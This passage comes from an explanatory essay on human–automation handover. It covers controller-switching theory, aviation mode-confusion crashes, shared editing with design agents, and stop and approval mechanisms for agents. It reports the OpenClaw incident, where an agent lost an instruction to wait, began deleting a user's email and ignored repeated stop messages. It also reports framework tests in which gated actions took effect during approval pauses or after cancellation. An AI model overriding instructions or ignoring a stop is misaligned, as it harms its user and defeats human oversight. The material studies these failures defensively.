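*Hysteresis* avoids the fixed wait by allowing a switch only when another option is clearly better. In the 1999 paper, a supervisor chooses among $m$ controllers for a process whose dynamics are only roughly known. Each controller is paired with a different model of the process, and the supervisor scores each model by its prediction errors, discounting old errors at a forgetting rate $\lambda_f$. It changes controller only when the current model's score is worse than the best one by a factor of at least $1 + h$. A very bad controller can therefore be replaced quickly, while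 noise doesn't make two similar controllers keep replacing each other. Hespanha and Morse prove that this produces an average dwell time of $\ln(1+h)/(2\lambda_f m)$. With two controllers, a 50% margin and a forgetting rate of 0.01 per second, that is about 10 seconds. Earlier analyses mostly had to show that switching eventually stopped, which it usually doesn't when the process is noisy.

### Controllers that tolerate any switching

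Waiting between switches is unnecessary if the designer can choose how to implement the controllers. *Switching Between Stabilizing Controllers* (Hespanha and Morse, 2002) proves that any finite set of linear controllers that each stabilise the same linear plant can be implemented so that the loop remains stable under every switching pattern.

The result depends on the difference between a controller's behaviour and its *realization*, the specific memory numbers and update rules that produce that behaviour. Many realizations give exactly the same response from measurement to valve. If one controller runs without switching, the choice of realization hardly matters once the initial transient has died away, but every switch starts a new transient.

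Their construction uses the *Youla parameterization*, a formula that expresses every linear controller able to stabilise a given plant as a fixed part plus an adjustable part. The fixed part contains a model of the plant, and the adjustable part is a stable filter. Only the filter changes at a switch.

For a plant that is stable by itself, like the heated tank, the fixed part is just a copy of the plant model. The controller feeds its own valve signal to the copy, and adds the copy's predicted heating to the measured error. With the setpoint at 50 °C and an unheated temperature of 25 °C, this sum is

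$$50 - (25 + \text{actual heating}) + \text{predicted heating} = 25,$$

if the model is right. The effect of the valve has cancelled out. For the tank's PI controller, the filter turns out to be multiplication by 2, so the valve goes to the 50% that the setpoint requires. If a draught cools the tank by 5 degrees, the sum becomes 30 and the valve opens to 60%.

A gentler controller with half the gain ($K_p = 1$) has a different filter, whose response to a steady input starts equal to the input and rises to twice the input over a few minutes. The supervisor can switch between the two filters any number of times. Their effect on the valve doesn't feed back into their input, so there's no loop for the switching to add energy to. An unstable plant first needs a fixed part that stabilises it, and then the same approach applies.

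The filters themselves must also tolerate switching. Hespanha and Morse give two ways to ensure this. One is to reset the filters' memory at each switch, for example to zero. The other is to rescale the filters' memories so that they share a common Lyapunov function, which is always possible for stable filters and makes a reset unnecessary. However, Paxman and Vinnicombe warn that resetting the whole of an ordinary controller to zero can even make the loop unstable.

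The guarantee still holds if the plant model has small errors. It requires a larger memory, but the size depends on the complexity of the plant and the controllers, not on the number of controllers. As a demonstration, Hespanha and Morse simulated the roll angle of an aircraft with a fast controller that was sensitive to measurement noise and a slow one that wasn't. They used the slow one while the noise was high and the fast one the rest of the time. They chose the switching times by hand because the theorem guarantees stability but doesn't cover when switching is a good idea.

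It doesn't guarantee a smooth valve signal either. If the tank is steady at 50 °C and the supervisor switches to the gentler filter with its memory reset to zero, the valve drops from 50% to 25% before recovering. *Multi-Controller Design under Uncontrolled and Controlled Switching* (Jiang and Hespanha, 2009) uses an implementation equivalent to running all the filters on the same input and selecting one output. Once the tank's filters have settled, they both output 50%, so the switch causes no jump. According to the paper, when the designer doesn't control the timing of switches, the worst-case performance can't be better than that of the worst controller running alone.

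Later work mostly tries to improve the transients. In Paxman and Vinnicombe's spring example, the controllers are pure gains, so they have no memory to reset. Rebuilding them with extra memory makes the same switching pattern stable, but the plant's state takes more than 50 seconds to settle. Resetting the extra memory based on that state makes the plant settle much faster, even when the controller has to estimate the state.

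In *On Controller Initialization in Multivariable Switching Systems* (2012), Pour Safaei, Hespanha and Stewart choose the new filter's starting memory to minimise tracking error and control effort after the switch. Their method adds a stability guarantee to starting-state matching. The loop is stable if switches are infrequent enough on average, and if they aren't, an extra constraint on the starting memory restores stability. In simulations of a flexible beam with two switches, their method produced smaller swings than resetting the memory to zero. Leaving the memory alone, which the 2002 theorem also permits, produced swings several times larger than either of these methods.

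Gradual switching still needs this kind of design. In *Switching Between Multivariable Controllers*, Niemann, Stoustrup and Abrahamsen (2004) fade linearly from one stabilising controller to another by mixing their outputs. The loop is unstable when the second controller makes up between about 67% and 99.995% of the mixture. Fading in the Youla filter from zero to full strength instead keeps the loop stable at every setting.

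The 2002 theorem assumes that the plant stays the same. *A separation principle for linear switching systems* (Blanchini, Miani and Mesquine, 2008) extends it to a plant that itself jumps between known configurations, such as a machine that changes gear. For such a plant, a stabilising set of controllers no longer always exists, and the paper derives the conditions under which one does. One result is a controller that acts only when the configuration changes. The proof requires the controller to receive the current configuration exactly and without delay.

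### What carries over to an operator and an agent

The dwell-time argument supports a rule against rapid alternation, and the rule can apply only to handing control back to the agent. Suppose the operator can take over at any moment, but the agent can't have control back until a little more than 23 seconds after the takeover. Each takeover and the handback that follows it are then more than 23 seconds apart, so the average is above 11.5 seconds per switch. In the two-matrix example, that meets Hespanha and Morse's 1999 condition without delaying any takeover. If the task is stable when nobody is acting on it, a stop doesn't need to wait either, because it adds one switch and can raise the energy only once.

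Hysteresis is just as easy to apply. If a car asks its driver to take over when its confidence in the lane markings falls below 70%, and offers to resume at 71%, a worn stretch of road could cause several handovers a minute. Requiring 90% before it offers to resume would prevent most of them. The stricter threshold should apply only when the car is taking control back, because a driver who wants control shouldn't have to prove that she would drive better.

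These numbers don't apply to a human operator, because the 11.5 seconds came from two known matrices and an operator is not a fixed linear controller. Her responses change with practice and tiredness, and may also change with the switching itself, for example if she starts correcting harder after a bad handback. Nobody can measure a reliable $\lambda$ or $\mu$ for responses that change in this way. The analysis also assumes that one party acts at a time, so it doesn't cover a human and an autopilot opposing each other on the same controls.

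The 2002 construction is even harder to apply here. It requires the designer to rebuild every controller around the same plant model and sometimes to set the controller's memory when control switches. An engineer can do this with software, but can't reset a human operator's memory to zero or replace it with a better-scaled one.

No such theorem covers language-model agents. Their policies are far from linear, and a mistaken booking doesn't fade over time as an error in the tank's temperature does. Without that decay, $\lambda = 0$ and the formula $\ln(\mu)/\lambda$ gives no finite waiting time. Suppose the Lisbon traveller changes the hotel booking to four nights, and the agent changes it back to three each time it regains control because its plan still has three. Waiting an hour between handovers won't help, because somebody has to correct the plan. A minimum holding time may still be worthwhile,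 since it gives the user time to check the agent's work and tell it what she has changed, but the designer will have to find the right length by testing it with users.

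## Making it clear who is in control

A well-matched memory and a sensible waiting time don't help an operator who is wrong about which controller is active. A *mode* is a setting that decides how a machine responds to its inputs, like caps lock on a keyboard. *Mode confusion* means being wrong about the automation's mode or about who is in control. The founding studies are about pilots. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected airline crews' accounts of being surprised by their flight computers, watched pilots retrain for highly automated aircraft, and tested twenty airline pilots in a simulator.

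### How pilots lose track of the mode

Mode errors on early computers usually did little harm, because the computer acted only when its user gave a command, and a wrong command was soon obvious. A flight computer can fly an airliner from take-off to landing, and a wrong setting may have no visible effect for a long time, so a pilot can make a mode error by doing nothing.

Modern automation also has more modes. Pilots of the aircraft that Sarter and Woods studied had at least five ways to change altitude, and the information about which modes were active was spread over several displays. Some mode changes happen without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or the system prevents an unsafe manoeuvre.

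The same input can also have different effects at different times. Sarter and Woods describe the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, in which a pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target and had already begun levelling off. In that phase, the selection started an "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot maintains speed by lowering the nose, regardless of any altitude limits in its program. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

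Weak feedback makes such errors harder to catch. On one aircraft, the same window showed either a vertical speed or a descent angle, so 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost alike. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who meant to set that angle but set the vertical speed instead would descend about four times as fast as intended.

In the simulator, 65% of the pilots did not realise during an aborted take-off that the *autothrottle*, which moves the thrust levers automatically, was controlling engine power, and they left it on. Only four of the twenty managed the automation completely correctly, and one of those said he had just followed the procedure. Some pilots described the settings accurately afterwards, so they had the knowledge but hadn't used it under pressure. Sarter and Woods designed the flight to expose such gaps, so these figures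 don't measure how often the errors happen on ordinary flights.

### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300, was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the lever for *go-around* mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from an abandoned landing. The aircraft crashed 100 seconds later, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs those 100 seconds.

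Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above its proper path. The captain told the first officer to disengage go-around mode and descend back to the path. Thirteen seconds after the lever was triggered, the crew switched on both autopilots, for reasons that are not clear from the cockpit recording. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots commanded a climb while the first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward to descend.

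The wheel moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail. The autopilot could also move the whole horizontal stabilizer, the larger surface they are attached to. Over about 18 seconds it moved the stabilizer from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to the limit, while the elevators pointed the other way. The crew continued the approach without noticing how far out of balance the aircraft was.

The autopilots were on for only about 30 seconds, but the stabilizer stayed where they had left it. A protection system detected that the wing was close to stalling and added thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over at about 510 feet and decided to go around. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed, stalled and fell.

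This resembles the windup of the tank's integral term. The autopilot kept correcting an error it could not remove, because the first officer was working against it. According to the University of Bielefeld's *The A300 Crash in Nagoya*, the autopilot reacted to the lack of climb by trimming the nose further up. However, the accumulated correction was in the stabilizer's position, which is part of the world state, so disconnecting the autopilot did not clear it.

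The captain knew that go-around mode was on, and after his first instruction he mentioned it to the first officer twice more. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, neither pilot sufficiently understood the mode change or what the autopilot would do when someone pushed against it. They seem to have believed that pushing hard enough would give them control, and a larger "GO AROUND" sign would not have corrected that belief.

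Airbus had already designed a modification that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot applied force to the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. The crew's struggle with the autopilots took place entirely above that height, but Airbus had only recommended the modification, not required it, and this aircraft didn't have it. French, American and Japanese authorities ordered it after the crash. The commission wanted Airbus to go further and let pilots take control safely at any height and in any phase of flight by applying enough force. It also asked for a function to prevent the stabilizer and elevators from opposing each other for long, and for a warning to alert the crew to the stabilizer's movement. It recommended better training too, but doubted that training alone could prepare crews to use unfamiliar functions in an emergency.

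### San Francisco, 2013

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on its approach to San Francisco on 6 July 2013. A trainee captain was flying, and the instructor beside him was supervising for the first time. The trainee had set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) recounts that he then chose a mode called "flight level change", expecting it to make the aircraft descend faster. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so the automation started a climb instead.

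The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and no longer controls speed. A green HOLD appeared on the display in front of each pilot. Neither noticed it, nor did the third pilot observing from the seat behind.

At 500 feet the aircraft was at its target speed of 137 knots and only slightly high, so the approach looked better than it was. The engines were still idling, and the speed kept falling. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward 28 seconds after the speed dropped below 137 knots, too late for the aircraft to climb away. It struck the seawall before the runway, and three passengers died.

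Cox, who helped investigate the accident, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that all three pilots thought the autothrottle should have engaged automatically and held the speed. The 777 does have a "wakeup" feature that engages the autothrottle when the speed drops 8 knots below a reference value, but it doesn't work in HOLD. Boeing had added HOLD so that pilots could adjust the thrust briefly without disengaging the autothrottle. Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, the training slides omitted it, and the simulator exercise on the feature didn't demonstrate it. Many other 777 pilots whom the investigators interviewed were also unaware of it.

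The crew nearly restored speed control by accident. Each pilot had a *flight director*, a display of the pitch and roll to follow. When the autopilot and both flight directors are off, the autothrottle returns to controlling speed. *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), shows that the crew turned each flight director off but never had both off at once.

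NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) attributes the crash to the crew's mishandling of the descent and poor monitoring of speed, and lists the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor. According to KQED, Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have maintained speed after the pilot put it in HOLD, and American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. Cox stresses the crew's duty to fly the aircraft whatever the automation is doing. It was a clear day, and adding normal thrust at 500 feet would have saved the landing. Both arguments have merit, but a misunderstanding shared by so many trained pilots is at least partly a design problem.

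In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the US aviation regulator to review how the 777 controls airspeed and use the results to make such systems more intuitive. It also asked for design requirements for a low-energy alert suited to the phase of flight. The aircraft's existing low-speed warning was meant for cruising. Near the ground, a useful alert has to come earlier, because the crew has little height to spare and the engines need time to respond.

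At Nagoya, the autopilot kept its authority despite the pilot's push, whereas at San Francisco, moving the levers took authority away from the autothrottle and nobody realised. Making every manual input disconnect the automation would fix the first problem, but it could make the second more common unless the crew can't miss the disconnection.

### Searching for disagreements before use

Designers can look for mode confusion, where the user is wrong about which mode the machine is in, before anybody uses the machine. They describe the machine as a *state machine*, a list of modes and the events that lead from one to another, and describe the user's beliefs in the same way. A computer then searches for sequences of events after which the two descriptions no longer match. Rushby (2002) set out the method in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises*.

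A simplified version of the 777's autothrottle has three modes. Speed holds the selected speed, Climb sets climbing thrust, and Hold leaves the levers alone. If the autopilot is off and the aircraft is below its selected altitude, suppose that the pilot's actions have these effects:

| Present mode | Select level change | Pull levers to idle | Turn both flight directors off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Climb | Speed | Speed |
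| Climb | Climb | Hold | Speed |
| Hold | Climb | Hold | Speed |

The pilot in this example believes there are only two modes. He thinks that pulling the levers back during a climb cancels the climb and returns the autothrottle to Speed. His beliefs about the other actions match the table.

Let $m$ be the machine's mode and $b$ the mode the pilot believes it is in. After an action $a$, the pair changes by

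$$(m, b) \rightarrow (\delta(m,a),\ \hat\delta(b,a)),$$

where $\delta$ is the machine's rule and $\hat\delta$ is the pilot's. The search starts with (Speed, Speed), tries all three actions, adds any new pairs to a list, and repeats this for each new pair until no more appear.

Selecting level change leads to (Climb, Climb), which still agree. Pulling the levers to idle then leads to (Hold, Speed), where the pilot thinks the autothrottle is controlling the speed but it isn't. The search finds the San Francisco trap in two actions. Of the six possible pairs, only these three are reachable.

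The search also suggests why a pilot can hold the false belief for years. From (Hold, Speed), selecting level change or turning off both flight directors makes the pilot's belief match the machine's state again. A pilot who happens to do either before the speed drops never learns that he was wrong.

The same search can treat automatic changes as events that alter $m$ but leave $b$ unchanged unless the pilot notices them. Rushby applied the method to the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner and found a known way it can surprise pilots. If the pilot adjusts the climb while the aircraft is levelling off, the adjustment cancels the levelling-off and the aircraft climbs through its assigned altitude.

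A designer can test a remedy by changing the table and repeating the search. If pulling the levers in Climb leads to Speed, the disagreement disappears, but the pilot loses the temporary manual control Boeing wanted to provide. If the wakeup feature also works in Hold, the pair (Hold, Speed) is still reachable, but it ends when the speed falls 8 knots below the reference value. That seems the better compromise, since the pilot keeps temporary control and the dangerous part of the disagreement is short.

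*Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2002) uses a similar combined model to check whether the display and the manual give the user enough information to follow the machine. In the example, if a pilot reads the green HOLD and knows what it means, his model has a third mode and always agrees with the machine. The display therefore passes the check, although three pilots missed the green HOLD in the real cockpit.

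So the result depends heavily on which beliefs the designer puts in. Rushby suggests they can come from human-factors experts or training materials. Training materials would have been a good source for the 777, because the slides left out the exception. Several plausible but incomplete models are probably more useful than one model of an ideal pilot. Even then, the search finds only places where a misunderstanding is possible and can't predict how often a tired crew will misunderstand.

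### Cursors and permissions

A browser agent also has modes, such as working freely, waiting for approval and standing by while the user has the cursor. Feng and colleagues describe another, *watch mode*, in which the agent needs the user's direct supervision on sensitive pages such as a bank's. OpenAI's agents stopped taking their regular screenshots in this mode. Feng and colleagues point out that a user who is required to watch may still not be paying attention.

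The effect of typed text can also depend on where the user enters it. If the Lisbon traveller types "Friday" into the chat, she is instructing the agent, whereas typing it into the airline's form changes the booking. When she and the agent can both click in the same window, separate pointers and a clear indicator of who holds the cursor would help her keep track of who is acting. The indicator should match what the software actually allows each of them to do. If she has pressed stop but an action is still under way, it should not yet show that she alone is in control.

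Permission levels are a less visible kind of mode. Feng and colleagues mention the auto-run setting in the coding tool then called Cursor, which lets the agent approve its own actions. An agent asked to tidy a folder may list proposed deletions when auto-run is off, but delete the files without asking when it is on. Similarly, the traveller might click "always allow" during a hotel search and give the agent permission for everything on that website, including payments. She would still expect the agent to ask before paying, although its software would no longer require it to.

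Sarter and Woods discuss "management by consent", in which every member of a team, human or machine, must agree to an input before it takes effect. They object that checking every input brings back much of the work that automation was supposed to remove. Asking for consent only when the agent's permissions increase would take much less work. The agent's software could still reduce permissions by itself, for instance on a bank's website, but it should announce the reduction. An autothrottle with less authority than the crew thought was enough to cause the Asiana accident.

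State-machine checking is feasible for the software that controls an agent's permissions because that software may have only a few modes, whereas a language model has too many possible responses to list. If the agent, the user or nobody can hold the cursor, approval can be on or off, and the task can be running or paused, there are 12 combinations. Pairing each with the 12 combinations the user might believe are current gives 144 pairs, which a computer can search almost instantly. This would find permission rules that mislead the user, but not cases where the model misunderstands its instructions.

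### Two editors on one canvas

An agent and a user may also work on the same thing at once. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied this with professional designers in Figma, a program for designing websites and apps. Their agent worked on the canvas one visible step at a time, with a small character marking its position. It planned a step, carried it out, compared the canvas before and after, and repeated this up to ten times.

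In the first study, ten designers each did a 15-minute task and a 25-minute task with the agent. Seeing its steps helped them notice misunderstandings early and prepare their own work for the next part. But the agent couldn't tell their edits from its own, and it sometimes misread or undid theirs. Designers who had experienced this stopped intervening while it worked. As at Nagoya, the automation treated a person's deliberate action as an error to correct.

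The researchers then built a second agent, CLEO, which recorded who had made each change. It noted what the user had done between requests and kept separate summaries of the user's and the agent's actions during a task. It changed its plan only if the user's edits conflicted with the plan or suggested a new direction. Twelve designers each used CLEO for two design tasks. The next day, they reviewed recordings of their sessions and explained their actions.

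The sessions contained 255 turns, each covering everything the agent did in response to one request. The designers worked concurrently with the agent in 34% of them. Some edited the element that it was editing, or changed one element to demonstrate what they wanted. Others completed a step that the agent had not reached, or copied its unfinished work and developed the copy separately. They gave it new spoken instructions or tasks in 27% of turns and stopped it in 7%. In 69% they left it alone for at least part of the turn. (One turn could include several of these.)

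Designers also joined in for reasons other than correcting the agent. Seeing half-finished work gave some of them new ideas, and several found it easier to adjust details such as spacing by hand than to describe them. Designers tended to work alongside CLEO when they had nothing more important to do and expected direct help to succeed. They mostly watched when they didn't yet know what it could do.

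The study is good evidence that designers will use shared control when it's available. It is weaker evidence that sharing control produces better work, because no group did the same tasks with a locked canvas. The two agents also had different users and tasks. CLEO tracked edits and also let people interrupt with new instructions, so the increase in participation can't all be attributed to its record of who did what.

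### One party in control, or two

*Exclusive authority* means that only one party can affect the task at a time. The display then only has to show who is in control, and software can enforce this by rejecting the other party's actions. It's also easier to keep the waiting controller's memory up to date when all the changes come from one source. The disadvantage is that even a small correction requires two handovers. A designer who wants to move a heading by a few pixels must stop the agent, make the change, tell the agent about it and start the agent again.

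*Shared authority* lets both the agent and the user act, so the user can easily make small corrections and show what she means without stopping the task. But the software must record who made each change, determine whether an edit is a correction or separate work, and have a rule for conflicts. Sharing is less risky on a design canvas than on an aircraft or in a payment form, because mistakes on a canvas are usually easy to reverse.

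Dividing the task can combine some of the advantages. A pilot may control the aircraft's pitch while the autothrottle controls its speed, so each has sole authority over one part. This works as long as the boundary is visible. At San Francisco, control of speed passed back to the pilot without his knowledge. The arrangement at Nagoya was worse, because the pilot and the autopilot were both controlling pitch, the pilot with the elevators and the autopilot with the stabilizer.

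On a canvas, software could lock only the element the agent is changing. Son and colleagues propose that when a user copies unfinished work, the agent should continue with the original and leave the copy alone. They also propose that when the user completes one of the agent's pending steps, the agent should drop that step from its plan. Some of their participants wanted to drag the agent's character to where it should work on the canvas, which would also show how control is divided.

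For the Lisbon trip, the traveller and the agent could probably both edit the itinerary safely at the same time if the software labelled every change with its author and could restore earlier versions. The payment page should have only one controller at a time. If the traveller changes the dates while the agent is clicking "buy", the agent could buy the wrong ticket, and a record of who did what wouldn't make it refundable.

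## Stopping an agent in the middle of an action

Suppose the Lisbon traveller presses stop just after the agent has clicked "pay" for the hotel. The agent has already bought the flight and was going to book a restaurant next. Pressing stop can prevent the restaurant booking, but it can't undo the flight purchase. The hotel payment is harder to handle because her browser has already sent the request, and the hotel's payment system may or may not have acted on it.

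A stop can prevent an action only before its commit point. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) places an email's commit point at the moment when the tool hands the email over for delivery, not when the action is prepared or submitted. After the commit point, somebody has to repair the result with a further action, such as a refund.

### Getting the stop through

A stop is a command, so it can get stuck behind other commands. According to tl-elliptec's *The stop() command*, from the manual of a motor-control library, the library sends a stop ahead of its queue because a stop that waited for the command in progress, as ordinary commands do, would arrive too late. Even then, the stop can't interrupt a move to a set position, so the motor finishes the move first.

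In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, couldn't get a stop command through to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes instructions by chat message. Willison (2026) quotes her posts and transcribes her screenshot. Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the agent's transcript by replacing older parts with a summary, and the agent lost her instruction to wait. It then began running commands to clear out her old email.

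At 6:00 pm Yue used her phone to ask the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She ran to the computer that hosted it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent that she couldn't stop it until she had killed all the processes there.

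OpenClaw already had a stop command. Before the code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* (OpenClaw), the software recognized "/stop" or any of six words, including "stop", "abort" and "wait", but only if the word was the whole message. None of Yue's messages matched, so the software presumably passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. OpenClaw's (2026) release notes for version 2026.2.24 list all three of her phrases, or close variants, as new stop triggers, along with equivalents in other languages.

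A longer list helps, but someone in a panic can always type something that isn't on it. A stop button doesn't depend on wording. OpenClaw's web interface already had one, but Yue was using a chat app. Background processes are another gap. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a process that the agent has started needs a separate kill command, and the suggested method is to ask the agent to run it, which is a poor arrangement when the agent has stopped following instructions.

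The public evidence about what happened in the inbox comes from Yue. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) cites one news article, which relies on her account. But the old code is consistent with her account of the ignored messages. Another problem was that her rule about asking first was in the transcript, where compaction could remove it. A permission setting outside the transcript would have survived, and the software could have enforced it regardless of what was in the model's context.

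### Four ways to stop

Once the software has recognised a stop, it should start no new actions. It can abort the action in progress at once, finish the current step, continue to the next safe point, or move to a safe state that the designer has prepared.

The best choice depends on the task. The hotel payment is one example. Another is an agent that is moving a company's 10,000 files to a new server, in 25 projects of 400 files each. For each file, the agent makes a copy, checks it, updates the index that other programs use to find the file, and deletes the original. This takes three seconds per file.

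| Choice | Payment, just after the click | Migration, halfway through a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Abort at once | The page closes, but the hotel may still take the money | The new server has a partial copy, and the original still works |
| Finish the step | The agent waits to find out whether the payment went through | The new server has a full copy that no program uses yet |
| Continue to a safe point | The agent also saves the booking reference | The file, or its whole project, has moved |
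| Move to a safe state | If the hotel has only reserved the money, its software releases it | All programs go back to using the old server |

Closing the page is a safe way to abort the payment before the click. After the click, closing it only hides the outcome, and the traveller may pay twice because she thinks the first payment failed. It is better to wait a few seconds for the reply, even if she then has to ask for a refund.

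Some payments have two commit points. The seller first authorizes the payment, which reserves the money, and later captures it, which takes the money. Khan notes that blocking the capture leaves the authorization in place. Stopping the payment completely therefore also requires releasing the reservation, which usually only the seller's software can do.

Designers create safe points largely by putting steps in a good order. The migration, for example, can abort safely during a copy because the agent deletes each original only after checking its copy, so a working version of the file always exists. If the agent deleted the original before checking the copy, an abort between those two steps could lose the file.

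If each file can move independently, the agent is never more than three seconds from a safe point. But if a project works only when all its files are on the same server, the next safe point is the end of the project, which may be 20 minutes away. That is too long for an operator who has just noticed that the agent is copying to the wrong server. The designer can prepare a safe state by keeping the original files and the old index until the whole project has moved. A stop then switches the programs back to the old index, which might take a second. This requires extra disk space, and the designer has to plan for it before the migration begins. Any changes that people have made to the new copies would also have to be recovered.

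A reasonable rule is to abort a step that hasn't reached its commit point, and to finish one that has if it is short. Long steps that can't safely stop halfway need a safe state prepared in advance.

European law is closer to this rule than to an immediate halt. Under the current text of the EU AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk AI system so that the people overseeing it can intervene, or can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Overseers must also be able to override or reverse the system's output. These abilities must be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances.

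The article doesn't define a safe state. A button that froze the file migration with half a project on each server might fail the requirement, while one that took a second longer to restore the old index would probably meet it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the organisation using it to put in place, so the stop function doesn't have to be inside the agent.

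These duties don't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery, toys and lifts. An agent that books holidays or tidies an inbox would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would do little to help someone in Yue's position.

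### What a stop promises

Developers often build agents on a *framework*, ready-made software that runs the agent's loop and provides controls such as approval requests, cancellation and time limits. Khan sets out what an operator would reasonably expect from these controls, in four promises about *gated* actions (those that the operator has put under such a control):

- While the agent is paused for approval, no gated action takes effect.
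- An action that the operator has rejected never takes effect.
- Resuming the task repeats nothing, so each action takes effect at most once.
- After the operator has seen that the task is cancelled or out of time, none of its actions takes effect.

An action counts as taking effect when it passes its commit point. The length of the pause doesn't matter. This is important because the operator may need several minutes to decide. The promises don't include undoing anything.

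Khan tested six widely used open-source frameworks with small programs that contained no language model, so any failure must have come from the framework's own control software. Each program recorded when an action took effect and how many times. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure. Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

None of the six frameworks provided all the guarantees that applied to it. Five of them can pause for approval before an action. In all five, another action from the same task could take effect while the operator was still deciding. Rejecting it sooner would not have helped, because the action had taken effect before the framework could accept an answer. The sixth framework requests feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no approval pause to test.

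The results for resuming were better. Two frameworks, which implement the same design in different programming languages, repeated an action they had already completed. Three others had saved the results of their completed steps and repeated nothing. In at least some circumstances, all six frameworks let an action take effect after they had confirmed its cancellation. The results for time limits varied the most. One framework doesn't allow a time limit on a kind of tool it can't interrupt, which is sensible because it couldn't enforce the limit.

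Khan also tested Temporal, an engine for long-running business processes that records each completed step. It repeated nothing after a restart, but when one part of a process waited for approval, the other parts kept going. Temporal's documentation doesn't claim that they would stop. Good records prevent completed steps from being repeated, but pausing the whole process requires a separate mechanism.

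The frameworks' developers never formally guaranteed the four promises. Khan infers them from the names of the controls, from documentation and from common advice to developers, and describes the problem as a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get. That seems fair, since someone who configures an agent to ask before issuing a refund can reasonably expect it to wait for an answer.

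### How often the gap matters

Failures during approval pauses depend on which actions the model chooses and when. In tasks that Khan selected as likely to expose the gap, real models running on one of the frameworks hit it in 215 of 1,200 runs. The count ranged from 0 to 133 out of 300 runs, depending on the model.

The combination of actions that Khan had been measuring was much rarer in ordinary work. Khan ran GPT-4o (a 2024 model) and a Claude model on τ-bench, a benchmark by other researchers that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Over 431 turns in which the models used tools, 71 batches of actions included one that would have needed approval, and none of the 71 had the combination. The models tended to look up what they needed and then make changes one at a time.

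In a related and more serious pattern, a decision on one consequential action would not have held back another. This occurred in 9 of GPT-4o's 52 batches and in none of Claude's 19. It could arise in tasks that need at least two consequential changes, which make up 39% of the shop tasks and 30% of the airline tasks, judging by the benchmark's reference answers.

Khan also found 13 relevant failures in public bug reports. Six involved repeated work and two involved cancellation. The other five concerned the handling of several approval requests at once, but no user reported an action taking effect while they were still deciding. (They might not have noticed, or might have blamed the tool.)

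The gap is therefore real but rarely encountered, mainly because current models usually make changes one at a time. The frameworks don't require this, so a developer who switches to a model that does more things at once could lose this protection without changing any code.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan proves that a framework that lets an agent do several things at once has three options during an approval pause. It can make all other consequential actions wait, let some of them through, or send every action through a checkpoint that accounts for the pause. Khan built such a checkpoint, SoundGate, outside the frameworks so that one gate could serve all six.

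Before a tool does anything with an outside effect, it must submit the action to the gate. The submission contains the identity of the run and a key for the action, such as "pay hotel, three nights". The gate then makes these checks in order:

1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If the operator has rejected the action, refuse.
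4. If the action needs approval, hold it until the operator decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool runs only after the gate releases the call. If the traveller cancels while the hotel payment is waiting for her approval, the gate drops the payment. A part of the agent that hasn't registered the cancellation may submit the payment again, but the first check rejects it. If the agent crashes after paying and restarts from an earlier step, it resubmits the payment with the same key, and the second check rejects it. Lookups don't go through the gate, so the agent can keep reading web pages while a payment awaits approval. It might then plan around information that her decision will make out of date.

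Each payment needs its own key, which the agent reuses if it retries that payment. If the agent made up a new key for every attempt, the gate couldn't detect a repeated payment. If it used the same key for two different payments, the gate would block the second one, which is inconvenient, but somebody will notice it.

In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every failure measured in the six frameworks, including all 215 from the runs with real models, and still released approved actions. It also did little harm to normal work. In 20 shop episodes from τ-bench, it released all 20 changes the agent submitted, typically delaying each by about a millisecond in episodes that lasted over half a minute. The agent scored higher with the gate than without it in three episodes and lower in five. Khan attributes these differences to chance variation in the models, since the gate had refused nothing, but 20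 episodes are too few to rule out a small effect.

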